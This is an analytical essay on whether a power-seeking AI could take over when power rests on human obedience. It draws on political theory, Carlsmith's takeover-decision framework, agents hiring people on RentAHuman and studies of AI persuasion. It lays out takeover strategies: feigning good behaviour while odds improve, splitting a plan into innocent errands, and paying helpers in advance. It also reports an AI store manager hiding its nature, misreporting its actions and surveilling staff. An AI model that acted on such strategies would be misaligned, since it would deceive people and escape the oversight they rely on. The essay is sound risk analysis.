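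Rights could also make the eventual conflict worse. An AI that would have attacked early, when people had some chance of winning, might instead trade for years, spend its earnings on becoming more powerful and attack when it could no longer lose. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights the AI would have attacked anyway, so at worst rights delay a war. This reply assumes that war is otherwise almost certain. If people could have controlled the AI without trading with it, rights would have given it a legal way to get money and hire people, the first two steps in the argument that intelligence is enough.

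To reduce this danger, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to buy weapons or political influence, and could require them to report how they use their computing power. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs any right to copy themselves freely. They would grant the other rights before AIs are dangerous, because even with contracts each side would attack if it expected the other to. An early grant would show good faith because humans would be giving something up. The duties would have to take effect early too, since a court can fine an AI only while the AI is too weak to ignore the court.

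## The case that power rests on obedience people can withdraw

A court that fines an AI needs someone at a bank to move the money, and rulers depend on other people in the same way. In about 1548, Étienne de La Boétie, a French student of about eighteen, wrote *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, an essay on why whole nations put up with a single tyrant. He observed that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, like the least of his subjects, and can spy on them and beat them only with the eyes and arms they lend him. They therefore don't need to fight him. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," La Boétie told them. The tyrant would then fall like a statue that had lost its pedestal.

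If this is right about tyrants, an AI should be even easier to refuse, since it starts without a body. But it may need less human help with surveillance than a tyrant does. A king needed informers to learn what his subjects were saying, while an AI with access to people's messages could read them itself.

### Why people obey anyway

La Boétie says so few nations take his advice partly because people get used to servitude. The first generation under a tyrant submits because it has to, but its children have known nothing else and think submission is natural. He compares them to King Mithridates, who trained himself to drink poison.

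The rest of La Boétie's answer is that many people profit from the tyranny. Five or six men have direct access to the tyrant. Six hundred more profit under them, and those six hundred give jobs in the provinces and the treasury to six thousand others. Below them, hundreds of thousands each gain a little, until almost as many people benefit from the tyranny as would benefit from freedom. The tyrant uses some of his subjects to control the others, as a woodcutter splits a log with a wedge of the same wood.

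This makes refusal harder than La Boétie suggests. He says people need only wish for liberty to have it, which may be true if a million of them refuse together, but the first person to refuse is more like the cook who walks out alone. The tyrant has reason to worry too, because the people closest to him know how he treats those he no longer needs. La Boétie claims that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by their guards.

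Nearly two centuries later, David Hume made a similar argument about soldiers in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He argued that the governed always have more force than their governors, so governors have only opinion to support them. A sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to win over the mamluks, the soldiers he used to do it.

Hume uses "opinion" to mean three beliefs: that the government is useful, that the ruler has a right to rule, and that people have a right to their property. He thinks fear and the hope of reward can strengthen a government but can't create one. One man can physically hurt only the people near him, so people fear a tyrant because they expect others to obey him. Similarly, people look for favours from someone who already has authority or seems likely to get it.

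An AI could avoid part of this difficulty by paying in advance. A courier who has already been paid needn't care whether the client has any authority. But the money depends on Hume's third belief, because it is useful only while banks and shops accept that the AI, or whoever is acting for it, may spend it. A suspicious government could freeze the account.

Karnofsky expects AIs to promise people a reward after the takeover, but such promises would be harder to believe. A helper would have to trust that the AI would win and that it would then reward someone it no longer needed. Human leaders have eased such doubts by letting their supporters meet and share what they knew, so that a leader who cheated one of them would risk losing them all. An AI that kept its helpers apart to preserve secrecy couldn't earn their trust this way.

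Hume also argues, in *Of the Original Contract*, that authority had to begin with consent, but his reason may not apply to AI. He starts from the premise that people are nearly equal in strength and, before education, in intelligence. He infers that no one could have subdued the rest alone, so the rest must at first have agreed to obey. Someone who expects AIs to be far more intelligent than people, or to control thousands of robots, can accept this argument about human rulers and still deny that we can learn much about AI from it.

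### How refusal works, and how often

In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, the American political scientist Gene Sharp (1990) developed the idea into a theory of resistance. He lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, the number of people who help, their skills and knowledge, habits and beliefs that favour obedience, material resources, and the means to punish. An AI would have its own skills and could do much of the paperwork that rulers leave to officials, but it would have to get authority, material resources and the means to punish elsewhere.

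A ruler can punish disobedience, but this doesn't always restore his power. Police and soldiers have to carry out the punishment, and they may do it badly or mutiny. The people they punish may also keep refusing, just as soldiers often hold their positions under fire. Sharp adds that rulers need more than grudging compliance. This is easier to believe of an employer who depends on engineers than of one who needs ditches dug.

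Sharp thinks refusal works only if it is widespread and continues under repression. That requires organisations the ruler doesn't control, such as churches, unions, towns and professional bodies. Without them, a united minority can deal with everyone else "one by one". His advice also depends on the ruler's police and officials being people, so it would be much less useful if AI did their jobs.

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan tested how well such campaigns work in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to bring down a government, drive out an occupier or win independence for a territory. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated goal within a year of its peak and had clearly contributed to that result. Of the mainly nonviolent campaigns, 53% succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. The average nonviolent campaign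 had over 200,000 participants, about four times as many as the average violent one. Chenoweth and Stephan think this larger turnout is the main reason nonviolent campaigns succeeded more often, partly because a large and varied crowd is more likely to win over soldiers and officials.

The 53% success rate covers only recorded campaigns, so it does not measure an oppressed population's chance of freeing itself. Most such populations never start a campaign, and the police may crush many attempts before they are large enough for historians to notice. People may also choose peaceful methods more often where the government is already weak, which would make those methods look more effective than they are. Alexei Anisin argued in 2020 that the data left out some campaigns and counted others as nonviolent although protesters had rioted. Chenoweth reported the same year that success had become rarer,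 with fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and about 8% of violent ones succeeding since 2010.

These figures give some support to La Boétie, since unarmed people have brought down many governments that had armies. But all the campaigns opposed human rulers who depended on human soldiers, and the participants knew whom they were resisting.

### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

People who want to refuse together need to know when to do it. Barry Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats this as a coordination problem. Officials respect citizens' rights only if it is in their interest, which it is if citizens would react together to a violation. But citizens' situations differ, so they often disagree about what counts as a violation and have trouble settling the matter by themselves.

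Suppose that farmers and traders can stop a ruler only if both groups resist. Each group loses 1 if it resists and gains 3 if the ruler is stopped. The farmers should resist if they think there is more than a one-in-three chance that the traders will too. If the ruler seizes some grain and the farmers think the traders see this as an ordinary tax, they might put the chance at 10%. They would then give in, even if they were sure the ruler had wronged them. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a ruler can get away with something that nearly everyone resents.

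A clear public rule can raise the chance that people withdraw their obedience together. Weingast applies his model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, after which Parliament listed things no king could do, such as keep an army in peacetime without its consent. Members of Parliament who disagreed about whether a king was governing well could still agree about whether he had broken that rule.

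The same reasoning applies to the people who carry out a ruler's orders. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, argue that human rights laws can affect what officials expect each other to do when ordered to violate those rights. This requires the laws to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. An official who expects colleagues to refuse an order has less to fear from refusing it too. Publicising a law can therefore make it more effective even if no court enforces it.

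People can refuse to support a seizure of power only if they recognise it. Most would recognise a military coup, but people have no similar agreement on what an AI would have to do before everyone should stop working for it. A clerk who registered land for the human allies of Karnofsky's AIs would see an ordinary sale and have no reason to refuse.

Requiring every AI that runs on servers to have a named person who can switch it off might help. An inspector could check whether that rule was being followed, whereas a rule against AIs having too much influence would leave people arguing about how much was too much. Even the off-switch rule would do little against an AI that stayed on its developer's own servers and appeared to be doing its job.

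### Why the cleverest people don't rule

All this suggests that an AI would need people's obedience. A second argument is that intelligence isn't very good at getting it. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) doubts that individual intelligence made humans powerful. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from what millions of people have learned, built and organised.

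An AI could learn much of this by reading, and Grace guesses that AIs would be better than people at absorbing information and at coordinating. But what a person can do also depends on whether they have a job, whether others listen to them and whether they are a citizen or the president. People may decline to give AIs such positions. If an AI's owners keep everything it earns, it can work for years without becoming richer.

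Intelligence doesn't seem to overwhelm other advantages among people, either. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than people of average IQ. Elected politicians are only somewhat more intelligent than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. She sees no reason to assume that someone with more intelligence but less money, fewer allies and a worse reputation will eventually come out ahead.

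One reply is that people's intelligence falls within such a narrow range that its effects could be hard to see in this evidence, even if it mattered more than anything else. Grace answers that the range can be wide. In chess, about 2,000 points separate the best and worst players on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. An amateur is, by a rough guess, between 400 and 2,800 points better than someone who moves at random.

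Her example shows that people can differ a great deal in a skill, but it doesn't show what happens when something surpasses the best of them. On the Elo scale, a player rated 800 points above an opponent should score about 99 points out of 100, and the best chess programs now have roughly that lead over the world's best human players. But chess gives both sides the same pieces, so it leaves out the money, allies and reputation that Grace asks about. The evidence about salaries includes those things but doesn't cover minds far above the human range. Neither covers an AI that is much more intelligent than anyone alive and starts with nothing.

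### What an AI would need besides intelligence

Grace thinks trust would be a particular problem for AIs. Employers don't know what an AI wants, so they may prefer a slightly less capable person or a simpler program for sensitive work. Distrust would matter less if the AI were vastly better than the alternatives, or if its rivals were AIs that nobody understood either.

Some tasks may also leave little room for improvement. A careful child can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, and even a superintelligence might not be able to predict next month's weather. In contests, opponents adapt. Grace imagines that people would soon learn to resist much better advertisements, and that brilliant AI prosecutors would face brilliant AI defence lawyers. Such a balance depends on defenders having AIs as good as the attackers'.

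Physical work takes time however good the plan is. The F-35 fighter jet took about fifteen years to go from first design to large-scale production, and an aircraft carrier can take ten years to build. Some of that time is lost to arguments and mistakes, which an AI might avoid, but much of it is spent building factories, testing parts and waiting for results. An AI that hired strangers online to build a new weapon would also have to train and equip them. The longer this took, the more chances people would have to notice and stop it. This objection is weaker against the AIs Karnofsky describes, which are prepared to behave well for years.

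Poleg, who writes a newsletter on technology, thinks people already know how to solve many of their problems and mostly lack the agreement to do it. If every car drove itself perfectly, there would still be traffic jams, because each car would still put getting its own passenger home first. A system that controlled all the cars might end the jams by making some people wait, but people would have to accept it. Poleg doesn't find this reassuring, because AI might be able to persuade people, watch them and enforce rules on a scale no human institution has managed.

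### When the AI is an organisation

The Manhattan Project may be Grace's best evidence that cleverness has limits. About 100,000 people took several years to build an atomic bomb, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the century. She concludes that we shouldn't expect something a little smarter than a person to do what a whole society can, since that would overestimate its abilities by a factor of about 100,000.

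Karnofsky's scenario has 300 million AI copies, enough to staff 3,000 Manhattan Projects. Grace's argument is a reason to doubt that one clever AI could take over, but it hardly applies to a very large number of AIs working together. She accepts this, and says that whether AIs could take over probably depends on how much thinking they do in total and how much of it serves their own goals. If they spent nearly all of it on their owners' business, even a huge number of AIs might have little effort to spare for a takeover.

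Grace also points out that companies fit much of the standard argument for AI risk. They have goals that differ from most people's, they seek power, and they can do things that no individual could. They cause real problems, but they haven't taken over the world. Grace mentions one possible reason, which is that companies are made of people. An oil company's accountants can report it to the police, and its drivers can go on strike. An organisation made of copies of one AI would have no human staff to do either.

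The copies would have to cooperate with each other. In a 2025 essay on when to worry about AIs seeking power, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, thinks copies of one model are more likely to share long-term goals than different models are. He adds that each copy might instead want power for itself, and compares this to cloning a psychopathic egoist. Their developer could also monitor the messages they send each other. So La Boétie's question about the tyrant's helpers would apply to AIs as well as people.

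### When a takeover would be worth the risk

An AI that could take over might still decide not to try. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith (2024) describes the decision as a choice between the AI's favourite takeover plan and its best alternative. The choice depends on how much the AI likes that alternative, how much it would value having taken over, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get there, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be.

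In the later essay, Carlsmith applies nearly the same scheme to an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. She dislikes lying and stealing, and if she succeeded, she would have to live abroad under a false name. If she failed, she might go to prison. Someone with a good job and a family nearby might not be tempted, even though almost anyone could use $10 million.

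We can turn this into a rule. Let B be the value to the AI of its best alternative, W the value of a successful takeover after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the means, and L the value of failing. If p is its chance of success, trying is worth pW + (1 − p)L on average. As long as success is better than failure, the AI should try only if

p > (B − L)/(W − L)

The table shows how this threshold changes with some invented values.

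| Situation | B | W | L | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60 | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| It likes the alternative more | 90 | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| It dislikes the means | 60 | 80 | 0 | 75% |
| It fears failure more | 60 | 100 | −100 | 80% |
| It expects little from the alternative | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10% |

People's ability to refuse mostly affects p. Suppose a takeover needs the obedience of five separate groups, such as soldiers, bankers and power-station staff. If each has an independent 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all five do is about 59%. In the starting case, that is just too low for the gamble to be worthwhile, even though any one group would probably obey. The argument from obedience can therefore hold even if most people aren't brave, as long as there is enough doubt about them to make the gamble unattractive. However, the groups might not be independent.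 If a single trick could fool all five, the AI's chance of success would be close to 90%.

Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk avoid these complications by assuming that an AI could take over very easily and in many ways. Such an AI needn't worry about failure, and if it dislikes lying or killing, it can look for a method that involves neither. Even a slight preference for having taken over is then enough to motivate a takeover. Bostrom's example is an AI that has to make one paperclip and takes over the world so it can keep checking that it has done so. Carlsmith replies that this plan looks much less sensible if it carries even a 1% chance that someone shuts the AI down and destroys the paperclip.

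### Getting what it wants lawfully

The law could make working and trading a more attractive alternative to a takeover for AIs. People with different goals mostly pursue them by working, trading and voting rather than by overthrowing the government. In a comment on Carlsmith's 2024 post, Matthew Barnett argued that AIs could do the same. An AI that wanted paperclips could campaign for the right to own its labour, then sell its services and use the income to buy an enormous number of paperclips.

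War would use up more resources by comparison, and the AI might lose. Other AIs would also have reasons to resist, including AIs that didn't care about people but would do worse if a rival ruled the world. Barnett therefore expects any future wars to be between mixed groups of humans and AIs. He argues that even an AI that was very likely to win might calculate that conquest would leave it slightly worse off.

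Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights starts from a different assumption. They think AIs have little to lose now because the law treats them as property, while Barnett's AI expects to be able to change the law. If Barnett's AI thought its developer would retrain it next month, its lawful alternative would be worth little to it, as in the last row of the table. One commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* expects misaligned AIs to see almost no value in the peaceful alternatives people could offer, because their goals would have practically nothing in common with ours.

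Another commenter objected that a takeover could itself be lawful. AIs might invent an ideology so attractive that people chose to starve to feed the robot economy. Or they might use bribery to persuade politicians to legalise the heat from factories on the ocean floor, and the factories would then multiply until the oceans boiled. Barnett regarded the second example as violent and unlawful, but conceded that his argument doesn't cover a peaceful takeover in which people hand over control voluntarily. Law can keep agents with different goals from fighting only as long as they can't rewrite it to suit themselves.

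### Waiting for better odds

An AI that finds a takeover too risky today can wait. If it expects its chance of success to rise from 40% to 95%, it has a reason to behave well until then, as the AIs Karnofsky describes do. This would give people time, which Carlsmith hopes they could use to get weaker AIs to improve computer security and research on controlling stronger ones. He thinks people should both limit AIs' options and shape their motives, as societies prevent crime partly by making it difficult and partly by teaching children that it is wrong.

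Carlsmith considers it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI could take over easily if progress were very fast. He also thinks people may be able to avoid this, because slightly weaker AIs would already be guarding computers and watching for suspicious behaviour. But people would then depend on these guards, which might make a deal with the AI they were watching. Several AIs might also stop taking instructions at about the same time without any agreement between them. People would be like Hume's sultan, who could control everyone else only as long as his mamluks were willing to follow him.

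## Can an AI hire people to act for it?

Since February 2026, software agents have been able to hire people through a website called RentAHuman. An agent, or a person using the web page, posts a task, a price and the proof required, such as a photograph. People apply, and the poster picks one. The site holds the payment until the poster approves the proof, according to RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*. The site has more than 787,000 profiles of people for hire.

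Most of the tasks are errands. Semafor mentions counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour and playing exhibition badminton for $100 an hour. It also describes an agent that was helping to run a convention and paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low. *Hire a human* (2026), an El País article by Pérez Colomé, reports that somebody in Porto earned €9 for walking in slow circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and filming it, though the listing gave no reason for the task.

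### Who is posting the tasks?

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) studied the 303 listings visible on 20 February, about two weeks after the site opened. Each listing has a code that shows how it reached the site. 204 came through the web page, and programs sent the other 99. Of those 99, 52 used an API key, which lets any program use the site, and 47 used MCP, a standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools.

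Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT, found far fewer agents three months later. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings from 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. The poster was labelled as human in 676 listings, as an agent or bot in 72, and as "other" in 31. El País reported these figures in October.

The studies differ mainly because Mehta and Deshkumar counted channels, while the other study counted labels. Mehta and Deshkumar's listings also had labels, and 300 of the 303 were labeled "human", including all 99 that came from programs.

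| Listings | What the study counted | From programs or agents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 303 on 20 February | How the listing reached the site | 99 | 33% |
| The same 303 | The poster's label | 0 | 0% |
| 779 on 31 May | The poster's label | 72 | 9% |

The share also depends on the dates, because programs were most active in the first few days and their share fell to 24% after the launch week. YeckehZaare excluded advertisements and other listings that contained no task. The 72 listings with an agent label came from only 20 display names, so a few busy posters could change the share a lot.

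We can't tell from either figure how many AIs decided to hire someone. Users or the site choose the labels, and no public information lets anyone check them. Even a programmatic post may not come from an agent acting autonomously, since a person can write a short script that posts listings or tell an agent exactly what to post. Mehta and Deshkumar found signs of automation. One account posted 20 listings under three names, typically 28 seconds apart, and another poster told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer. This is good evidence that software did the posting, but a person may still have chosen the tasks.

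It can be hard to tell whether an agent posted a request on its own or for a person. In one of Mehta and Deshkumar's examples, an agent asked for someone to bring a cold drink to a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30, and they saw no sign that a person had reviewed the request. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes the listing, in which the agent explains that the Pepsi is for "my human David", so David probably asked for it. An agent's request can also be mistaken for a person's, because an agent that operates a web browser looks like an ordinary user. Alexander Liteplo, who founded the site, told El País that most listings come from people who run or use agents.

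An AI that wanted helpers would need the site to accept its listings and people to apply, whether or not the other employers on the site were AIs. The site is built to accept listings from AIs, and in February applicants had no reliable way to tell whether a person or a program would pay them.

### Cheap errands, few of them finished

People apply for these jobs, and hiring them is cheap. In Mehta and Deshkumar's sample, half of the listings attracted at least 29 applications. The median price was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings offered less than $10.

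Yet posters hired very few of these people. The 303 listings had room for 12,049 workers, because some were for hundreds of people to do the same thing, and posters had filled fewer than 3% of the places. Of 37 listings marked "completed", 35 showed no hires. When YeckehZaare counted, more than half of the 779 listings were marked "cancelled".

This is poor evidence that people would refuse to work for an AI, since plenty of people applied. Some posters may have been trying out a new website, and others may have got the work done without paying. One of the two researchers followed an Instagram page, as a listing required, and sent a screenshot to prove it, but nobody accepted the application or paid. An AI that treated people this way might get a few free errands, but it would have trouble getting the same people to help again.

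The low price also applies only to small jobs. An AI could pay 1,000 people to run one errand each for $25,000. Employing them full time at an illustrative salary of $50,000 a year would cost $50 million annually. Karnofsky's AIs, which need a base with servers and factories, would have to hire builders and electricians to work there every day. Liteplo says jobs on the site are basic because the company is focusing on tasks anyone can do, though people also post skilled jobs such as photography and software testing.

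An employer that can't visit also has difficulty checking the work. In YeckehZaare's sample, employers asked for a photograph in 37% of listings and for proof of the worker's identity in 31%. A photograph can show that a shop is open, but not whether an electrician has wired a building safely. The AI could hire a second electrician to inspect the work, as people do, but it would then have to trust that electrician.

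About half of the listings in YeckehZaare's study required someone to act in the physical world, including 75% of those with an agent label and 45% of those with a human label. We would expect this difference if agents hired people mostly for what software can't do. But YeckehZaare doesn't treat it as confirmed, partly because the agent-labeled listings came from so few posters.

### Workers who see only the task

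Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers see what a task is but not what it is for. One set of listings asked people to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours, a task that seems harmless whatever the poster's purpose. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, describes a hypothetical agent that divides a plan to spy on someone into small observations and gives each to a different stranger. The strangers would not know about each other, and only the agent and whoever instructed it would know the whole plan.

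Human criminals also hide the purpose of a task from their helpers, but they have to find and brief each one. An AI agent could write hundreds of such tasks in the time a person takes to write an email. Each worker would see no reason to refuse, like the clerk who registers land for an AI's human allies.

Dividing a plan among hired people works best when the AI needs information, because it can put the answers together itself. It is harder when the parts are physical. Ten suppliers can each deliver one part without knowing what it is for, but an AI without robots would need a person to assemble the parts, and that person would be in a better position to become suspicious. Some skilled work is also hard to do without knowing its purpose. For example, an engineer who doesn't know what a machine is for may not be able to repair it.

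The site's operators can see more than any one worker. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules to screen for things like requests to open accounts in bulk or to continue the conversation elsewhere. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, and the researchers judged only one of these harmless. Most of the abuse involved fraud, impersonation or fake attention on social media. The site appeared to have no such screening at the time.

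The researchers tested the rules on the same listings they had already studied, so the rules would probably make more mistakes on new ones. Posters could also reword their requests to avoid detection. Rules of this kind flag tasks that are suspicious in themselves, so they would miss a plan made entirely of innocent errands, especially if the agent used several accounts.

Payments leave a trail that may be harder to disguise. Of the 303 listings, 290 gave a price in dollars or euros and 13 in cryptocurrency. When a JURIST writer checked the site in 2026, payments went through ordinary cards and bank transfers. The site refused to offer the writer paid tasks because they had signed up from Iran. So the site and the banks can turn people away, and the police can trace the money to an account. The police will usually do this only after something has gone wrong, though, and the account may belong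 to someone whose agent did something they never asked for.

### Who is responsible for the crime?

English law has long held people responsible for crimes they commit through unsuspecting helpers. Krook, a legal researcher at the University of Antwerp, gives the example of a husband who handed his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder because his wife, who didn't know about the poison, was an "innocent agent".

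If an AI hires people to act for it, there may be no one to hold responsible for a crime that results. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to make lots of money. The agent starts an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people online to register a company and organise meetings. The user didn't intend a crime, the developer didn't foresee one, and the workers may believe the business is genuine. A court can't convict the AI either, because the law doesn't count it as a person.

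This gap is narrower than it may sound. A user who asks an agent to commit a crime is as guilty as one who asks a human accomplice. Workers who know what is going on are guilty too, and those who suspect it but deliberately avoid finding out may be. Krook considers four possible culprits in each of five scenarios and finds only one of the twenty clearly liable, the user who asked for the crime. But five of the twenty are the AI itself, so the count makes the gap look larger than it is. The one clear case may also be the most common. Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence of people using the site for abuse, but only hints of agents going beyond their instructions.

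An AI seeking power might not care who went to prison for its crimes, but the people helping it would. Under present law, workers are safe if they don't know they are helping with a crime, and if they ask questions, they might get an answer that makes it a crime to continue. Krook proposes strict liability, which means guilt without intent, for users and workers who take commonly known risks. Workers would then have a reason to ask who was hiring them and why, and to turn down jobs when they got no answer. The drawback is that courts might punish people whom an AI agent had fooled. That danger is greatest when the user is anonymous, since the worker may be the only person the police can find.

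The law doesn't yet establish who must pay a worker if the agent fails to. JURIST suggests three candidates: the agent's developer, the account's owner and the site.

### Agents as employers

A few agents have gone beyond errands and managed staff for months. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses, leased a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card. Luna chose the stock, advertised jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. It offered some of them work after one call of five to fifteen minutes. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent in charge of Andon Labs' café in Stockholm advertised for a barista, held the interviews and made the offers by itself.

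Luna sometimes didn't tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked. It said that mentioning this in the advertisement would "confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". The applicants' responses are therefore limited evidence of whether people will knowingly accept an AI as their boss.

The agents were poor managers. Luna lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened and had to email everyone to ask if somebody could come in. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 on sale. It also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for the shopfront. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a record of AI incidents, adds that Luna made false statements about what it had done and monitored its workers. In Stockholm, the agent ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and suggested cooking them in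 a high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026) reports that the baristas kept a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame" for its stranger purchases.

The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that in August, Luna became the first AI boss to fire a person, as far as Andon Labs knows. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and recommended dismissal only after people at the company told it to look up its own rules. They reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, one of the company's founders, thinks a human manager would have acted much sooner. An AI that depended on its staff to keep a power station running would need to keep much better track of its own rules.

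People can also take advantage of an AI employer or shopkeeper. In an earlier trial at Anthropic's office, staff persuaded an agent to sell them tungsten cubes at a loss. A later version made more money but was still naive about contracts and impostors. Luna's shop hasn't made a profit, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) links to a reporter's account of finding no customers there. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to advertise Andon Labs. The shop doesn't show that an AI can earn its employees' wages, though if Barmann is right, it may be a poor test of that.

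Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is weaker than the best models of late 2026, so some of these mistakes may soon disappear. But better models will still need somebody to sign contracts. Andon Labs holds the lease, legally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay, so the staff never had to rely on Luna's promises. An AI acting for itself would have to find a person or company to do the same. It would need only one of the millions of companies that exist, though, and that company might think it was just getting a cheap manager.

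## Can an AI persuade people well enough to rely on them?

An AI with no company to sign contracts for it might look for volunteers. Three different abilities matter here: changing what people think, getting them to act on it, and keeping their loyalty when they have something to lose. Someone who works at a power station might come to agree that it should close, and might even sign a petition to close it, but would probably still refuse to switch it off one night and lose their job. Researchers have plenty of good evidence about changing opinions, less about getting people to act, and very little about keeping their loyalty when they have something to lose.

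### Changing people's minds

AI is now more persuasive than some of the best human persuaders, at least by text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a person who tried to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They also included professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

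| Persuader | Average shift in opinion compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 14 points |

Of the people who began by opposing the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with between 24% and 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

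The AI seems to have won mostly by writing more. A debater took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. So these results don't show that AI understands people unusually well, which is one assumption of the argument from greater intelligence. An AI that can persuade people by writing more doesn't need that understanding to recruit them, but it might need it to judge which recruits would stay.

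### More claims, less accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier and much larger set of experiments, which tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Making a model ten times larger added only about 1.6 points. The most effective changes also tended to make the models include more factual claims in each conversation.

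When researchers told one version of GPT-4o to persuade people by relying on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims may have been a by-product of this approach rather than a reason it persuaded people, since telling another model to make things up increased its share of false claims but did not make it more persuasive.

In the 2025 experiments, tailoring the argument to the listener helped by less than half a point on average. This is surprising because Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, had found that GPT-4's lead over human debaters was large enough to distinguish from chance only when it had personal data. The 2025 experiments are better evidence because they are much larger, but their models knew only a few facts about each person, such as age,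 politics and reasons for holding an opinion. An AI that had read someone's private messages for years might tailor its arguments more effectively.

Listeners were bad at noticing false claims. In the contest with the debaters, people who heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had lied. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, so people had little chance to check anything. Someone who helped an AI for months would have many more chances to check what it said, and catching it in a single lie might be enough to make them stop helping.

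### How long the effect lasts

Most of the change in opinion wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the debaters' and AIs' listeners, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the debaters' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

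Changes to other kinds of belief fade at different speeds. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports that a five-minute chat with an AI made Democrats feel warmer towards Republicans, but most of this effect had gone within a week. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), an experiment with only about 50 people, a chatbot's influence on moral judgements was still measurable after two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an increase in intellectual humility among 400 people that had not faded at all after two weeks. Warmth towards the other party may fade faster because the news keeps reminding people why they dislike it, while nothing in daily life discourages humility as strongly.

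These experiments mostly measured the effect of one short conversation. They may be a poor guide to how well an AI could persuade someone it talked to every day, because it could repeat its arguments before they wore off. If an AI recruited someone with one conversation and then left them alone for a year, most of the effect would probably be gone.

### Getting people to act

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can change what people do, using real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Across two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked to an AI for about seven minutes. To sign a petition afterwards, they had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. Conversations about the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in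 one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

The results were less impressive for the more demanding requests in the first experiment. People gave an average of eight pence more to the organisation behind the petition. They could also raise money for it by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, which is dull work, and the AI got them to make only 2.3 extra clicks. That effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. Signatures, pence and clicks are hard to compare, but these results roughly fit the idea that persuasion works best when a request takes almost no effort or money.

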